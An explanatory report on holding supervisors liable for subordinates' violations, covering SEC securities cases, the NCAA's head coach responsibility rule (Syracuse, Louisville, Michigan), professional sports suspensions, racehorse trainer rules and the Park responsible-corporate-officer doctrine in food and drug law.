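In the SEC's *Division of Enforcement's Reply to Respondent Yancey's Post-Hearing Brief*, the enforcement staff relied on a chart in Penson's written procedures that named Yancey as Johnson's "regulatory supervisor" from 2009 to 2011. They pointed out that an employee had sent Yancey the chart to check, and that he had answered "Thanks." Penson had moved other people from Yancey to Pendergraft in the chart, but never Johnson. Pendergraft testified that he supervised only Johnson's business work and that somebody at Penson was responsible for Johnson's compliance. If so, Johnson had no compliance supervisor for nearly three years.

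The staff also argued, as a matter of law, that a chief executive has to delegate clearly and remains responsible if there is any confusion. In their view, the Salomon test exists to count people outside the normal chain of command as supervisors, so Yancey could not use it to show that he wasn't one. This is a fair reading of the test's origins. If several people can supervise one employee, showing that Pendergraft supervised Johnson does not by itself prove that Yancey had stopped doing so.

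Yancey replied that everyone at Penson knew who Johnson's boss was, and nearly every witness from the firm agreed. Pendergraft's emails dealt with Johnson's pay, budget, staff and leave, and Johnson kept him informed about regulators' examinations. The employee who maintained the chart testified that it was wrong, and other witnesses said that nobody at the firm used it to find out who supervised whom.

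Patil cleared Yancey. He held that delegation need not be in writing and that he should look at all the evidence. He found Pendergraft's account of who supervised Johnson's compliance the least credible testimony of the hearing. Pendergraft had gone to Hawaii despite a subpoena, and he seemed to be choosing his words to avoid incriminating himself. Yancey had also followed up by meeting Pendergraft regularly to discuss Johnson, and Pendergraft kept a desk in his office.

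The evidence supports that result, but Yancey's situation was unusual because Pendergraft ran the parent company, rather than working under Yancey, and had asked to supervise Johnson. A chief executive who delegates to a subordinate can normally take the job back or overrule the subordinate, which makes it harder to say that he has given up authority. The decision also creates a practical problem for regulators, because a firm can send them a chart of supervisors and later disown it. British regulators instead require financial firms to name the responsible managers in advance.

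### The compliance officer's dilemma

Under a broad test of authority, people who try to help can be punished for it. The staff's expert in Urban's case believed that anyone who gets involved in a compliance problem becomes a supervisor. On that view, every meeting Urban called about Glantz added to his risk. Urban lost his job and, by his own estimate, at least $800,000, and the SEC's case against him lasted more than two years. Calvert, who had twice received written warnings about Glantz's supervision, had faced no government action by the time of Murray's decision.

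One reply is that keeping quiet is not safe either. Feuerstein became a supervisor because his colleagues came to him, and the SEC criticised him for doing too little. This reply works for a lawyer whom management has already consulted, but it is weaker for a compliance officer who is still deciding whether to look into something. Another reply is that supervisors only have to act reasonably, as Murray found that Urban had, but that offers little reassurance to someone who has to go through a hearing to prove it.

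Under a narrow test, however, everyone can say that somebody else was the supervisor. Glantz's branch manager in Ohio said that the head of institutional sales was responsible for Glantz's larger accounts. Glantz said that the sales head had refused to supervise him, and the sales head's own boss testified that the department had never had that job.

David DeMuro, a former head of compliance at Lehman Brothers who testified for Urban, thought business managers should answer for failures to supervise. In his view, compliance staff only advise, unless the firm expressly gives them power over the business and they accept it. At Ferris, Baker Watts, his approach would still have covered Akers, Vaughan and Calvert, who all had real power over Glantz. When Murray ruled, the authorities had held only one of Glantz's undisputed supervisors to account. That was Vaughan, who had accepted a $50,000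 penalty and a six-month suspension from supervisory roles. So the gap in accountability at the firm came mostly from the SEC's choice of whom to charge, and a wider definition of supervisor would not have closed it.

Marc Steinberg, a law professor who also testified for Urban, proposed a definition in between, under which a supervisor is someone who knows, or reasonably should know, that they have been given authority and responsibility for controlling the activity. Murray rejected this because liability requires only negligence, which does not require knowledge, but Steinberg's "should know" standard does not require knowledge either. His definition seems the best of the three, because people could usually tell in advance whether it applied to them. It would probably have spared Urban while still covering First Albany's general counsel, who could fine brokers. Its drawback is that Feuerstein,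 who knew about a crime and did very little, might have escaped liability.

### Charging compliance officers

In their 2013 answers, the SEC's staff said that most supervision cases had been against business managers, and that the agency had charged firms' legal and compliance staff only when they had been given or had taken on supervisory responsibility. The recent cases of Boomer and Mezzatesta fit that description, since both were compliance chiefs who were also directly responsible for supervising the wrongdoers.

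A compliance officer can also be liable without being a supervisor. Thomas Delaney, Penson's compliance chief, had no power to hire, fire or discipline anyone in Johnson's department. Patil still fined him $20,000 for negligently causing Penson's violations. Delaney had assumed that the department was following the rule, had not told the employee who tested compliance about the department's difficulties, and had not followed up with the department when FINRA reported possible violations in October 2010. The staff had also charged Yancey with failing to supervise Delaney. That claim failed because Delaney, though careless, had not willfully helped Penson break the rule, so there was no underlying violation for Yancey to answer for.

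## Head coaches and team executives in sport

In US college sport, the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) holds a head coach responsible for everyone on the team's staff who reports to the coach, directly or indirectly. Charles Yancey escaped liability at Penson by showing that another executive had taken over supervision of one of his employees. A head coach can rarely use this defense, because anyone else who supervises an assistant usually reports to the head coach too.

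People in college sport have argued about how much the coach's own conduct should matter. The NCAA has rewritten its rule twice since 2005, making it harsher each time.

### How the NCAA binds coaches

The NCAA's member universities agree to follow its rules and to answer for staff who break them. Coaches become subject to the rules when they take a job at a member university, and their contracts normally require them to comply.

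The NCAA's enforcement staff investigate and bring charges. A panel of its Committee on Infractions, whose members come from the universities and the public, decides the case, and a separate committee hears appeals. The standard of proof is only credible information on which a reasonable person could rely, according to the NCAA's *University of Michigan Public Infractions Decision* (2025). The NCAA cannot subpoena anyone, but its rules require coaches to hand over their phones and answer questions. If they refuse, the panel may infer that the missing material would have supported the charge.

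In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled on a dispute between the NCAA and the basketball coach Jerry Tarkanian. It held that the NCAA was not acting as a government body, so the NCAA does not owe coaches the due process that the Constitution requires of governments.

The NCAA's strongest sanction against an individual is the show-cause order. While the order lasts, any member university that employs the coach must apply its restrictions or show the NCAA's infractions committee why it should not. Some orders bar the coach from all athletic work, and others are much lighter. An order applies at any university in the NCAA's three divisions, but not at a professional team.

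### From a duty to automatic responsibility

The rule has had three main versions:

- 2005: The head coach must promote an atmosphere of compliance and monitor what the staff do about it.
- October 2012: The NCAA also presumes that the coach is responsible for the staff's violations. The coach can rebut this by proving that he or she promoted compliance and monitored the staff.
- January 2023: The coach is responsible for the staff's violations regardless. When the NCAA (2021) announced the change, it said that promotion and monitoring would be "relevant to penalty determinations only".

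Suppose an assistant coach secretly gives a recruit cash. The head coach has held regular training sessions, checked the staff's phone logs and asked who paid for the recruit's visits. Under the 2005 version of the rule, the enforcement staff would have had to show what the head coach failed to do. Under the 2012 version, he would have had to produce evidence that he had supervised his staff, but good evidence would have cleared him. Since 2023, he has committed a violation regardless of his evidence, and his records can only reduce the penalty.

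The 2005 version of the rule was close to a negligence standard. The 2012 version kept that standard but reversed the burden of proof, much as section 20(a) does for people who control a company. The present version imposes strict liability, at least for the finding of a violation. Greenberg described the rule as vicarious liability in 2013, which was wrong then but fits the present version quite well.

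### What a coach has to show

The NCAA's *Head Coach Responsibility Educational Document* (2023) lists the evidence a panel will consider. A coach can show that he promoted compliance by telling staff what discipline to expect, taking part in their training, asking the compliance office before doing anything doubtful, and protecting people who report violations. Evidence of monitoring includes making spot checks, reviewing logs and forms, asking pointed questions, and paying attention to whether staff have broken the rules before.

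Much of this comes from the years when such evidence could clear a coach altogether. The older guidance that Greenberg reproduces is more concrete. For example, a coach should ask how a recruit paid for an unofficial visit to campus. The coach should also keep written records and tell the compliance office immediately about any red flag. The committee did not expect coaches to investigate wrongdoing themselves. The SEC asked more of Salomon's executives, who had to make sure that somebody investigated.

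Ignorance was a poor defence even before 2023. A law firm warned coaches in the National Law Review that "I didn't know it was going on" would do little to rebut the presumption. The firm counted 13 alleged violations of the head coach rule in 2017.

### How the penalty follows the violation

The NCAA sorts violations into levels. A Level I violation seriously threatens the integrity of college sport, for instance by giving a team a substantial advantage. Level II covers significant violations that give a smaller advantage, and Level III covers isolated or limited ones. The enforcement staff charge the head coach at the same level as the underlying violation, so an assistant's Level I violation leads to a Level I charge against the head coach.

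The panel then weighs aggravating and mitigating factors. Under the 2013 scale that Greenberg describes, a standard Level I case carried a suspension of 30% to 50% of a season and a show-cause order of two to five years. An aggravated case carried a longer suspension and an order of five to ten years. For Level II, the National Law Review put the maximum suspension at half a season. The NCAA has since raised some of these ranges. From August 2013 it could also suspend a head coach for certain Level III violations by assistants, even if the coach knew nothing about the violations.

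### Jim Boeheim at Syracuse

In January 2012 the Syracuse men's basketball team was undefeated when one of its best players became ineligible because of his academic record. After the NCAA refused to make an exception, university staff agreed that the player could ask a professor for a chance to raise an old grade. The professor assigned him a four-to-five-page paper, but Jim Boeheim's director of basketball operations and a receptionist wrote it, exchanging six new drafts by email in about a day. The new grade made him eligible again.

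The NCAA's *Syracuse University Public Infractions Decision* (2015) also describes a team supporter who paid five athletes a total of $8,335 in connection with volunteer work at a local YMCA. Boeheim, the head coach, knew that this man paid athletes. He assumed that the payments were proper and that the compliance office knew about them, but he did not check.

Boeheim could cite a long record of compliance work. Since 1992 he and his staff had met regularly with the compliance office and taken quizzes on the rules. He had also appointed two staff members as liaisons to that office, one of whom was the director of operations who helped write the paper.

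This conduct occurred before October 2012, so only the original duty to promote compliance and monitor staff applied. The panel found that Boeheim had failed at both. Its reasoning on promoting compliance is weak because it relied on his players and staff having misunderstood or broken the rules, a test that almost any coach in an infractions case would fail. The finding on monitoring is much stronger. Boeheim had hired the director to deal with the team's academic problems, so the director's academic work was an obvious thing to check.

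The panel suspended Boeheim for nine conference games. He appealed, arguing that the panel had used the wrong standard. According to the NCAA (2015), the appeals committee upheld the finding and kept the suspension at nine games, but had it start with the team's next game rather than with conference play. It made this change because Boeheim had no direct part in the violations.

Syracuse University's *Statement from Senior Vice President for Public Affairs Regarding NCAA Infractions Appeals* (2015) explains that the appeals committee found it an abuse of discretion to make Boeheim serve his suspension during conference play. Boeheim was therefore only partly right when he said, in Syracuse Athletics' *Boeheim Releases Statement* (2015), that the committee had found the suspension an abuse of discretion.

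### Rick Pitino at Louisville

Rick Pitino, who coached men's basketball at Louisville, lost one case under the presumption and won another.

The NCAA's *University of Louisville* (2017) describes how Andre McGee, director of basketball operations under head coach Rick Pitino, arranged striptease dances and sex acts for recruits, players and others. The NCAA found that Pitino had failed to rebut the presumption that he was responsible for what McGee arranged. The violations began before that presumption existed; Kappel and Speegle (2017), in *Lighfoot's Take on the University of Louisville COI Report*, date them from December 2010 to July 2014.

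Pitino argued that a coach who sets the right tone and monitors his staff should not answer for an employee's secret wrongdoing. His lawyer called the finding "one of the weakest I've ever seen against a head coach" (Louisville Public Media, 2017) and criticised the original charge that Pitino had not actively looked for red flags. The panel suspended Pitino for five conference games and gave McGee a ten-year show-cause order. Louisville also lost its 2013 national championship. Pitino never served the suspension at Louisville because the university dismissed him in October 2017, shortly after federal prosecutors brought bribery charges over college basketball recruiting.

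Those charges led to the other NCAA case, which went to an independent panel that the association then used for complex matters. IARP's *University of Louisville Public Case Decision* (2023) sets out the allegation that Pitino had again failed to promote an atmosphere of compliance, this time in 2016 and 2017. The panel found that an assistant coach had knowingly helped arrange a cash payment to attract a recruit (IARP, *University of Louisville former assistant head coach involved in arrangement of recruiting*, 2022), but it cleared Pitino.

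A coach could therefore rebut the presumption even when an assistant committed a serious violation. Under the rule in force since 2023, Pitino would almost certainly have been responsible for that payment.

### Jim Harbaugh, Sherrone Moore and Michigan football

Connor Stalions specialised in decoding the signals that opposing football coaches use to call plays. Michigan hired him full-time in 2022, officially to work on recruiting, but he never did any. College teams may decode signals during a game or from television broadcasts, but they are not allowed to scout a future opponent's games in person. From 2021 to 2023 Stalions had a group of friends, interns and players, known as the KGB, film the sidelines at dozens of games involving 13 future opponents. In 2022 alone he spent nearly $35,000 on tickets, though he said some were for personal use or resale.

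The sign-stealing scheme began before the rule changed in January 2023 and continued afterward, so the NCAA panel applied both versions of the rule to Jim Harbaugh, the head coach. For the 2021 and 2022 seasons, he could have rebutted the presumption of responsibility. He argued that the sign stealing had raised no red flags that called for questioning his staff.

The panel answered that Harbaugh had been directly involved in hiring Stalions but had done nothing to find out how he got his information. Stalions testified that "no one really cared" how he did it, and a player said the football staff "went out of their way to not know". An intern said he raised the subject with an assistant coach, who told him he did not want to hear any more about it. Staff saw the compliance office as an obstacle or even an enemy.

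There is little direct evidence that Harbaugh knew about the filming. The panel wrote at one point that he was aware of the scheme, but then described his knowledge of sign stealing, which is legal. Michigan's chief compliance officer testified that if Harbaugh had thought in-person scouting was permissible, he would have had a team doing it regularly. That suggests he would not have knowingly approved it. The presumption made this largely irrelevant. Harbaugh had to show that he had monitored Stalions, and he had no evidence that he ever asked where the signals came from.

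He had no defence available for 2023, because he was automatically responsible for that season's scouting and for some much smaller violations. Two assistants had sent a recruit 95 text messages before the rules allowed it, and another had given $100 to a charity golf outing connected to a recruit's father.

The panel gave Harbaugh a ten-year show-cause order that bars him from all athletic work at member universities. It starts in August 2028, when an earlier four-year order ends. ABC News' *NCAA hands former Michigan coach Jim Harbaugh a 4-year show cause order* describes the earlier order, which came from a case about recruiting during the pandemic. Harbaugh also argued that a further finding would be double jeopardy, because his conference had already suspended him for three games over the scouting. The panel replied that a conference's penalty does not stop the NCAA from finding a violation.

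Stalions, who devised the scheme and sank his phone in a pond, received only eight years. Supervisors are usually punished much less than the people they failed to supervise, as Pitino was. But Harbaugh had also refused an interview, withheld his phone records and broken the rules before. Most of the ten-year orders that the panel cited for comparison went to people who had committed violations themselves and then refused to cooperate. The length of Harbaugh's order is therefore poor evidence of how severely a coach is punished for bad supervision alone. The order also did not affect the job he had taken by then as head coach of the Los Angeles Chargers, a professional team.

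The NCAA punished Sherrone Moore, an assistant who succeeded Harbaugh, for failing to cooperate, not under the head coach rule. About half an hour after the first news report, he deleted a thread of 52 text messages with Stalions from his phone. Michigan Athletics' *NCAA Makes Ruling on Michigan Scouting and Recruiting Case* reports that he received a two-year show-cause order with a three-game suspension, but could otherwise go on coaching.

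The university's fines could total $34 million to $36 million, according to Front Office Sports' *Michigan Embarks on Monthslong Appeal Process to Challenge Sign-Stealing Penalties*. Michigan and Moore appealed, but the San Mateo Daily Journal reported that they withdrew their appeals in autumn 2025.

The panel did not blame the chief compliance officer because it believed he had faced an "insurmountable challenge" with Harbaugh and his staff. It found the university responsible for a Level II failure to monitor the team and held the head coach responsible for the more serious violation. The SEC charged Theodore Urban even though he had faced similar hostility from the sales managers at Ferris, Baker Watts.

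### Suspensions in professional football and baseball

Professional leagues leave more to their commissioner, who can discipline a club's executives under powers that the owners have given him.

In March 2012 the National Football League suspended Sean Payton, head coach of the New Orleans Saints, for a full season without pay. His defensive coordinator, Gregg Williams, had run a fund that rewarded players for hits that injured opponents. The league accepted that Payton did not run the fund or pay into it, but found that he knew of the allegations, made no proper inquiry and did not stop the payments. The league also suspended the general manager, Mickey Loomis, for eight games. The team's owner had told him to make sure any such scheme ended, and the league found that he had not.

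Major League Baseball suspended Jeff Luhnow, the general manager of the Houston Astros, and A. J. Hinch, the field manager, for the whole 2020 season. During the 2017 season their players had used a camera to read the opposing catcher's signs, then banged on a trash can to tell the batter which pitch was coming. Hinch disapproved and twice damaged the monitor the players were using, but he never told them to stop. Luhnow denied knowing about the scheme. The commissioner, Rob Manfred, doubted this but held Luhnow accountable whether or not he had known. The Astros dismissed both men on the day the league announced the suspensions.

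The case against Hinch is easy to defend because he knew what was happening and had the authority to stop it. Luhnow's suspension is harder to defend if he did not know, but Manfred had a justification. He had warned clubs in September 2017 that he would hold general managers and field managers accountable for electronic sign stealing, and Luhnow did not make sure that his staff complied.

In both sports the leaders fared worse than the players. Manfred gave the Astros' players immunity in return for testimony. The football league suspended four players over the Saints' fund, but Paul Tagliabue, a former commissioner, lifted the suspensions on appeal and put much of the blame on the coaches.

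### The racehorse trainer

Horse racing adopted strict responsibility decades before college sport did. Under the "absolute insurer" rule, a trainer is responsible for the horse's condition, no matter who gave it a banned drug. Racing officials can rarely prove whether a groom, a vet or a rival gave the drug. The trainer controls the stable and is in the best position to guard the horse.

Courts have disagreed about whether it is fair to hold racehorse trainers strictly responsible when their horses test positive for drugs. In 1946 Maryland's highest court struck down a rule that treated a positive test as conclusive proof against the trainer. California's Supreme Court upheld a strict rule two years later. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the US Supreme Court considered a New York rule that let trainers rebut the presumption of fault. The Court allowed the state to suspend a trainer before a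 hearing but required a prompt hearing afterwards.

Bob Baffert's horse Medina Spirit finished first in the 2021 Kentucky Derby and then tested positive for an anti-inflammatory drug banned on race day. Baffert's side attributed the result to an ointment for a skin condition. Kentucky's racing stewards still disqualified the horse, suspended Baffert for 90 days and fined him $7,500.

National anti-doping rules that took effect in 2023 also hold trainers liable without proof of fault, but a trainer who proves he was not at fault can avoid a suspension. The NCAA similarly separated liability from penalty that year, but its rules do not guarantee that a blameless coach will go unpunished.

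### More weight on individuals since 2024

When the NCAA bans a team from postseason games, the ban often falls on players who arrived after the violations. In January 2024 the NCAA (2024) adopted measures meant to concentrate penalties on the people responsible. The measures lengthened some penalties and, as the Michigan panel noted, made anyone involved in a violation subject to suspension, not only head coaches.

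The NCAA also kept its power to name senior university officials in public decisions. It may name a president if the university lacked control of its athletics program, and an athletics director if the university lacked control of the program or failed to monitor it. Being named is mild compared with what a head coach faces. The athletics director usually hires and can dismiss the head coach, but the head coach rule does not make the director responsible for the coach's violations.

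Michigan's case shows the same shift away from punishing players. The panel said a multi-year postseason ban would have been appropriate but would have unfairly penalised athletes for the conduct of staff who had left, so it fined the university instead. It also urged the NCAA's members to rewrite their penalty guidelines, which it considered no longer suited to modern college sport.

In June 2025, a federal judge approved a settlement that lets universities pay athletes directly. A new body, the College Sports Commission, enforces the settlement's limits on those payments, while the NCAA still enforces many other rules, including those on academic fraud. The two organisations therefore now divide responsibility for policing a coach's staff.

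### Is automatic responsibility fair?

Since 2023 a head coach can do everything the NCAA recommends and still have a serious violation on his record. Defenders of the rule usually reply that nobody has to be a head coach and that the job pays very well. Coaches also choose their assistants and benefit when those assistants cheat successfully. Michigan's record under Harbaugh was 61–24 before it hired Stalions full-time and 28–1 afterwards. Stalions may not have caused that improvement, but a coach with such results has little reason to look closely at what his staff are doing.

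There is also the practical argument that the NCAA cannot compel testimony and people destroy evidence. If it had to prove what the coach knew or neglected, the coaches whose staff were best at hiding violations would often escape punishment. But this argument supports the 2012 presumption just as well, because that presumption already made the coach produce the evidence. The 2023 change mainly affected coaches who could have proved that they did their job.

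The argument from pay works for a famous football coach, but the rule covers head coaches in every Division I sport, including many who earn far less. Coaches also cannot avoid the rule by choosing a different university, since nearly all the major ones belong to the NCAA. A volleyball or softball coach with a long show-cause order has far fewer other places to work than Harbaugh, who could move to a professional league.

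Automatic responsibility would be easier to defend if the penalty depended mainly on the coach's own fault. It depends heavily on what the subordinate did, because the coach's violation is assigned the same level as the subordinate's. A careful coach whose assistant commits a Level I violation starts at Level I, and good monitoring can reduce his penalty only within that level's scale. Since 2023 he also cannot appeal a core penalty within the normal range unless he successfully challenges the finding, the level or the classification of his case. The NCAA could fix much of this by adopting racing's approach and imposing no suspension or show-cause order on a coach who proves that he was not at fault.

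## Criminal liability of responsible corporate officers

Under US food and drug law, a court can imprison an executive for a violation by employees, even if he neither took part in it nor knew about it. Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine, or the Park doctrine, after its best-known defendant.

For most crimes, prosecutors have to prove a guilty mind (*mens rea*), for example that the accused knew what he was doing. Courts make an exception for public-welfare offences, such as selling contaminated food, because customers cannot inspect a warehouse or test a pill, and it is hard to prove what a distant executive knew. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 makes it a misdemeanour, punishable by up to one year in prison, to ship adulterated or misbranded food or drugs across state lines, whatever the shipper knew. Food counts as adulterated if the seller kept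 it in dirty conditions that may have contaminated it, even if nobody falls ill. The crime becomes a felony if the offender meant to defraud or mislead.

### Joseph Dotterweich

Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to customers. The National Library of Medicine's *U. S. v. Buffalo Pharmacal Co., Inc., and Joseph H. Dotterweich* lists digitalis, a heart medicine, and cascara, a laxative, among the products in the case. A jury convicted Dotterweich on three counts but could not agree on a verdict for the company. The court fined him $500 on each count and sentenced him to 60 days of probation.

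An appeals court overturned the conviction. Under the Act, a seller was safe from prosecution if its supplier had guaranteed in writing that the goods were lawful. The judges doubted that Congress would make an employee's guilt depend on whether his employer had obtained a guarantee, so they concluded that only the company could commit the crime.

In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned for the majority that a company can act only through people, and that a dishonest firm would treat fines on the company alone as a licence fee. He accepted that the law might be hard on "a person otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger", but said Congress had preferred to put the hardship on people who could at least inform themselves rather than on helpless customers.

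Frankfurter refused to define which employees stand in that relation and left the question to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, objected that "guilt is personal" and that nobody had shown that Dotterweich knew of the shipments. Murphy thought Congress had to say so clearly if it wanted such a person to be held criminally liable, and the Act never mentioned corporate officers.

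Congress has since mentioned responsible corporate officers explicitly in some environmental laws. The criminal provisions of the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act both define a "person" to include "any responsible corporate officer". This meets Murphy's objection about clarity. The definition does not create strict liability by itself, because the main offences in both Acts still require negligence or knowledge. The doctrine has also spread beyond criminal law. *Crime of Doing Nothing* (Clark, Callender and Kaveti, 2012) describes its use to impose civil and administrative penalties on officers.

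### John Park and the rodents

Park was president and chief executive of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about Acme's Philadelphia warehouse, where its inspectors had found rodent nests and droppings among bales of flour. In late 1971 inspectors spent 12 days at the company's Baltimore warehouse. They found droppings along the basement walls and in the room where meat hung, and a bale of lime Jello that a rodent had chewed into. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. When inspectors returned in March, the building was cleaner, but they still found signs of rodents and some contaminated food.

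Prosecutors charged both Acme and Park with five counts. Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial, where he was the only defence witness. He testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates", as the head of such a large company had to. After the January letter he had consulted the vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was already investigating and would put things right. Park did not believe he could have done anything more constructive.

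Under cross-examination, Park admitted that he had received the Philadelphia letter. He also admitted that, apart from the division head, the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities, and that the system "wasn't working perfectly". The prosecutor told the jury that Park's system had failed three times.

The judge told the jurors that they could not convict Park on his title alone, but that they could convict him even if he had not taken part in the violation or consciously done wrong. They had to decide whether he had "a position of authority and responsibility in the situation". They found him guilty on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

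An appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury might have convicted Park without finding that he had done anything wrong. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three and upheld the conviction. Chief Justice Warren Burger set out what prosecutors have to show:

- The officer's position gave him responsibility and authority to prevent the violation, or to correct it promptly.
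- He failed to do so.

Burger said that officers must look for violations and correct them and, above all, set up measures to prevent them. He conceded that this was demanding and "perhaps onerous", but thought the public could expect it of people who choose to run businesses that affect its health.

Park's defence that he had delegated the work was weak on the facts. He had known for more than a year that the same staff had let rodents into another warehouse, which is why the Court held that the jury was entitled to hear about the Philadelphia letter. A brokerage executive who relied on a subordinate after a similar warning would also risk SEC action.

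Justice Potter Stewart dissented, although he agreed with much of Burger's opinion. He read it as setting a negligence standard and objected that the trial judge had never told the jury this. In effect, Stewart wrote, the judge had told the jurors to convict Park if they concluded that he was guilty. Stewart was right that the instruction did not require the jurors to decide whether Park had been careless. A properly instructed jury might well have convicted him anyway.

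### When an officer is powerless

An officer can defend himself by claiming that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation, since the Act does not require what is "objectively impossible". He has to produce some evidence of this, and prosecutors must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he had the power. By contrast, a defendant who relies on the good-faith defence in section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act has to prove it himself.

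The defence is much narrower in substance, however. Suppose a food company tests its products as often as its best competitors do, and a contaminated batch still gets through. Taken literally, the defence would not help the chief executive, even though he took reasonable care, because he could have ordered more tests and so was not powerless.

Park never asked for a jury instruction on whether he was powerless to prevent the violations. The justices suggested in a footnote that such an instruction would probably not have helped him. Even if no chief executive could control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still have been able to keep 16 warehouses clean.

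### The Purdue executives

Park was fined $250, but an executive convicted today can face much heavier penalties. Michael Friedman, Paul Goldenheim and Howard Udell were senior officers of Purdue Frederick, whose employees had marketed the painkiller OxyContin as less addictive than its rivals. In 2007 the company pleaded guilty to a felony and agreed to pay about $600 million. The three men pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour as responsible officers. They admitted that they had the authority to prevent or correct the false claims, but not that they had known about them.

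A judge sentenced each of them to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a $5,000 fine. Together they had to give up about $34.5 million in pay. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, then excluded them from federal health programmes such as Medicare. During an exclusion, those programmes will not pay for anything the excluded person supplies, which effectively stops that person from working for any company that depends on federal health money.

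The department first set the exclusion at 20 years, then cut it to 15 because the men had helped law enforcement combat OxyContin abuse. An appeals board reduced it to 12, finding no substantial evidence that their crimes had harmed patients.

Federal law allows HHS to exclude a person for a misdemeanour "relating to fraud". The men argued in court that a crime that requires no guilty mind could not relate to fraud. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012) because the conduct behind their convictions was the company's fraud. Judge Stephen Williams objected that his colleagues had set no clear limit on how loose the connection to fraud could be.

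The executives did better on the length of the exclusion. The normal period was three years, and every longer exclusion the appeals board cited involved a felony or a prison term for Medicare fraud. The court told HHS to explain why these men deserved 12 years, but it did not say that 12 years was too long.

### Jack and Peter DeCoster

Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 about 56,000 Americans, by an official estimate, fell ill after eating eggs contaminated with salmonella, and investigators traced the outbreak to the company. These facts come from the Eighth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016).

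Some tests of the hens and barns had been positive for salmonella since 2006, and positive results became more frequent. But before July 2010 the company had tested its eggs only once, with a negative result, after an outbreak at a restaurant that bought from the company or one of its customers. The DeCosters had cleared salmonella from their Maine farms with the help of consultants. They hired the same consultants for Iowa but did not carry out the same measures effectively there. FDA inspectors later found live and dead rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters of one building. Employees had also falsified safety records and bribed an agriculture department inspector.

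Both men pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour. The government agreed that it had found nobody at the company who knew that the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge fined each of them $100,000 and sentenced them to three months in prison. They appealed against the prison terms, and the three appeal judges each took a different view:

- Judge Diana Murphy upheld the sentences. The DeCosters were answering for their own failures, she wrote, since Jack had decided which barns to test and Peter had run much of the rodent control. She found them negligent, but also held that the Constitution did not require a guilty mind for this crime.
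- Judge Raymond Gruender also upheld them, but only because the DeCosters had been negligent. He thought that *Park* requires negligence before a court can convict an officer for a subordinate's violation.
- Judge Arlen Beam dissented. He doubted that the two men had even been negligent, and thought that prison required some kind of guilty mind. Neither Dotterweich nor Park, he pointed out, had gone to prison.

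Beam's doubt that the DeCosters were negligent is unconvincing. He relied heavily on the government's concession that nobody knew about the contaminated eggs, but negligence depends on what they should have known, and they had years of positive tests from their own barns. His constitutional argument is more serious, and Gruender shared part of it.

### Prison without personal fault

The argument against prison sentences under the doctrine runs as follows:

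1. Imprisonment takes away a person's liberty, which the government may not do without due process of law.
2. Due process forbids imprisoning people who were not personally at fault, merely because of their relationship to an offender.
3. Under *Park*, a court can convict an officer without finding that he was personally at fault.
4. A prison sentence that rests only on such a conviction is therefore unconstitutional.

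Nobody disputes the first premise. The second premise has good support. The Eleventh Circuit endorsed it in 1999, and the highest courts of Georgia, Minnesota and Pennsylvania had already ruled against imprisoning people for vicarious liability.

The main difficulty for the second premise is that the Supreme Court allows some convictions without a guilty mind. It allows them for public-welfare offences if the penalty is relatively small, the conviction does not gravely damage the person's reputation, and Congress intended the result. Murphy thought the DeCosters' sentences met these conditions because three months was short, a misdemeanour did not brand them as felons, and the record showed no other civil sanctions against them.

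The Purdue case makes this less reassuring, because a misdemeanour conviction led to a 12-year exclusion. The D.C. Circuit also saw no due-process problem, since exclusion is not a criminal punishment and the government can choose whom it deals with. The other court approved the prison terms partly because no exclusion had followed, and neither court had to consider an officer who faced both prison and exclusion.

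Gruender disputed the argument's third premise. He read *Park* as containing a negligence test, so that a convicted officer is always personally at fault. Burger wrote that the Act punishes "neglect where the law requires care", and that an officer can usually prevent a violation with no more care than society might reasonably expect. In his dissent, Stewart called this negligence, and the majority did not contradict him. Gruender added that when a law has two plausible readings, judges should choose the one that avoids a constitutional problem.

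The reply works well for the DeCosters but less well for the doctrine in general. Burger also demanded "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance", which sounds like more than ordinary care, and he approved a jury instruction that did not mention care. If negligence is part of the crime, prosecutors should have to prove it to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt. The DeCosters' trial judge found negligence at sentencing, on the lower standard of more likely than not. The DeCosters had agreed to that standard in their plea deals, so the appeal did not settle what should happen at a trial.

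Supporters of the doctrine can also argue that the law would otherwise be hard to enforce. In 1943 the Third Circuit upheld a three-month sentence for a company president who had shipped adulterated eggs, reasoning that requiring proof of guilty knowledge would make the law "difficult if not impossible" to enforce. This is a good reason not to require knowledge, but prosecutors can prove negligence from test results, warning letters and the state of the barns. Writing negligence into the offence would remove most of the constitutional doubt without making enforcement much harder, and anyone who copied the doctrine for AI developers could also require negligence.

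The Supreme Court refused to hear the DeCosters' case in May 2017, according to Liskow's *U.S. Supreme Court's Decision Not to Take Certiorari*, and so left *Park* in place.

### Don Blankenship

Prosecutors convicted Don Blankenship, the chief executive of Massey Energy, without needing the responsible corporate officer doctrine. In April 2010 an accident at Massey's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Federal inspectors had found 549 violations there in 2009 alone.

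The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Blankenship* (2017) describes evidence that Blankenship received daily reports of safety violations. It also describes evidence that he told the man in charge of the mine that paying fines cost less than obeying the safety laws, and told him to reopen a section that lacked a legal return airway, part of the ventilation system. Bill Ross, a former manager, testified that he had warned Blankenship of a possible fatal accident, according to *Blankenship sentenced to a year in Federal prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of West Virginia.

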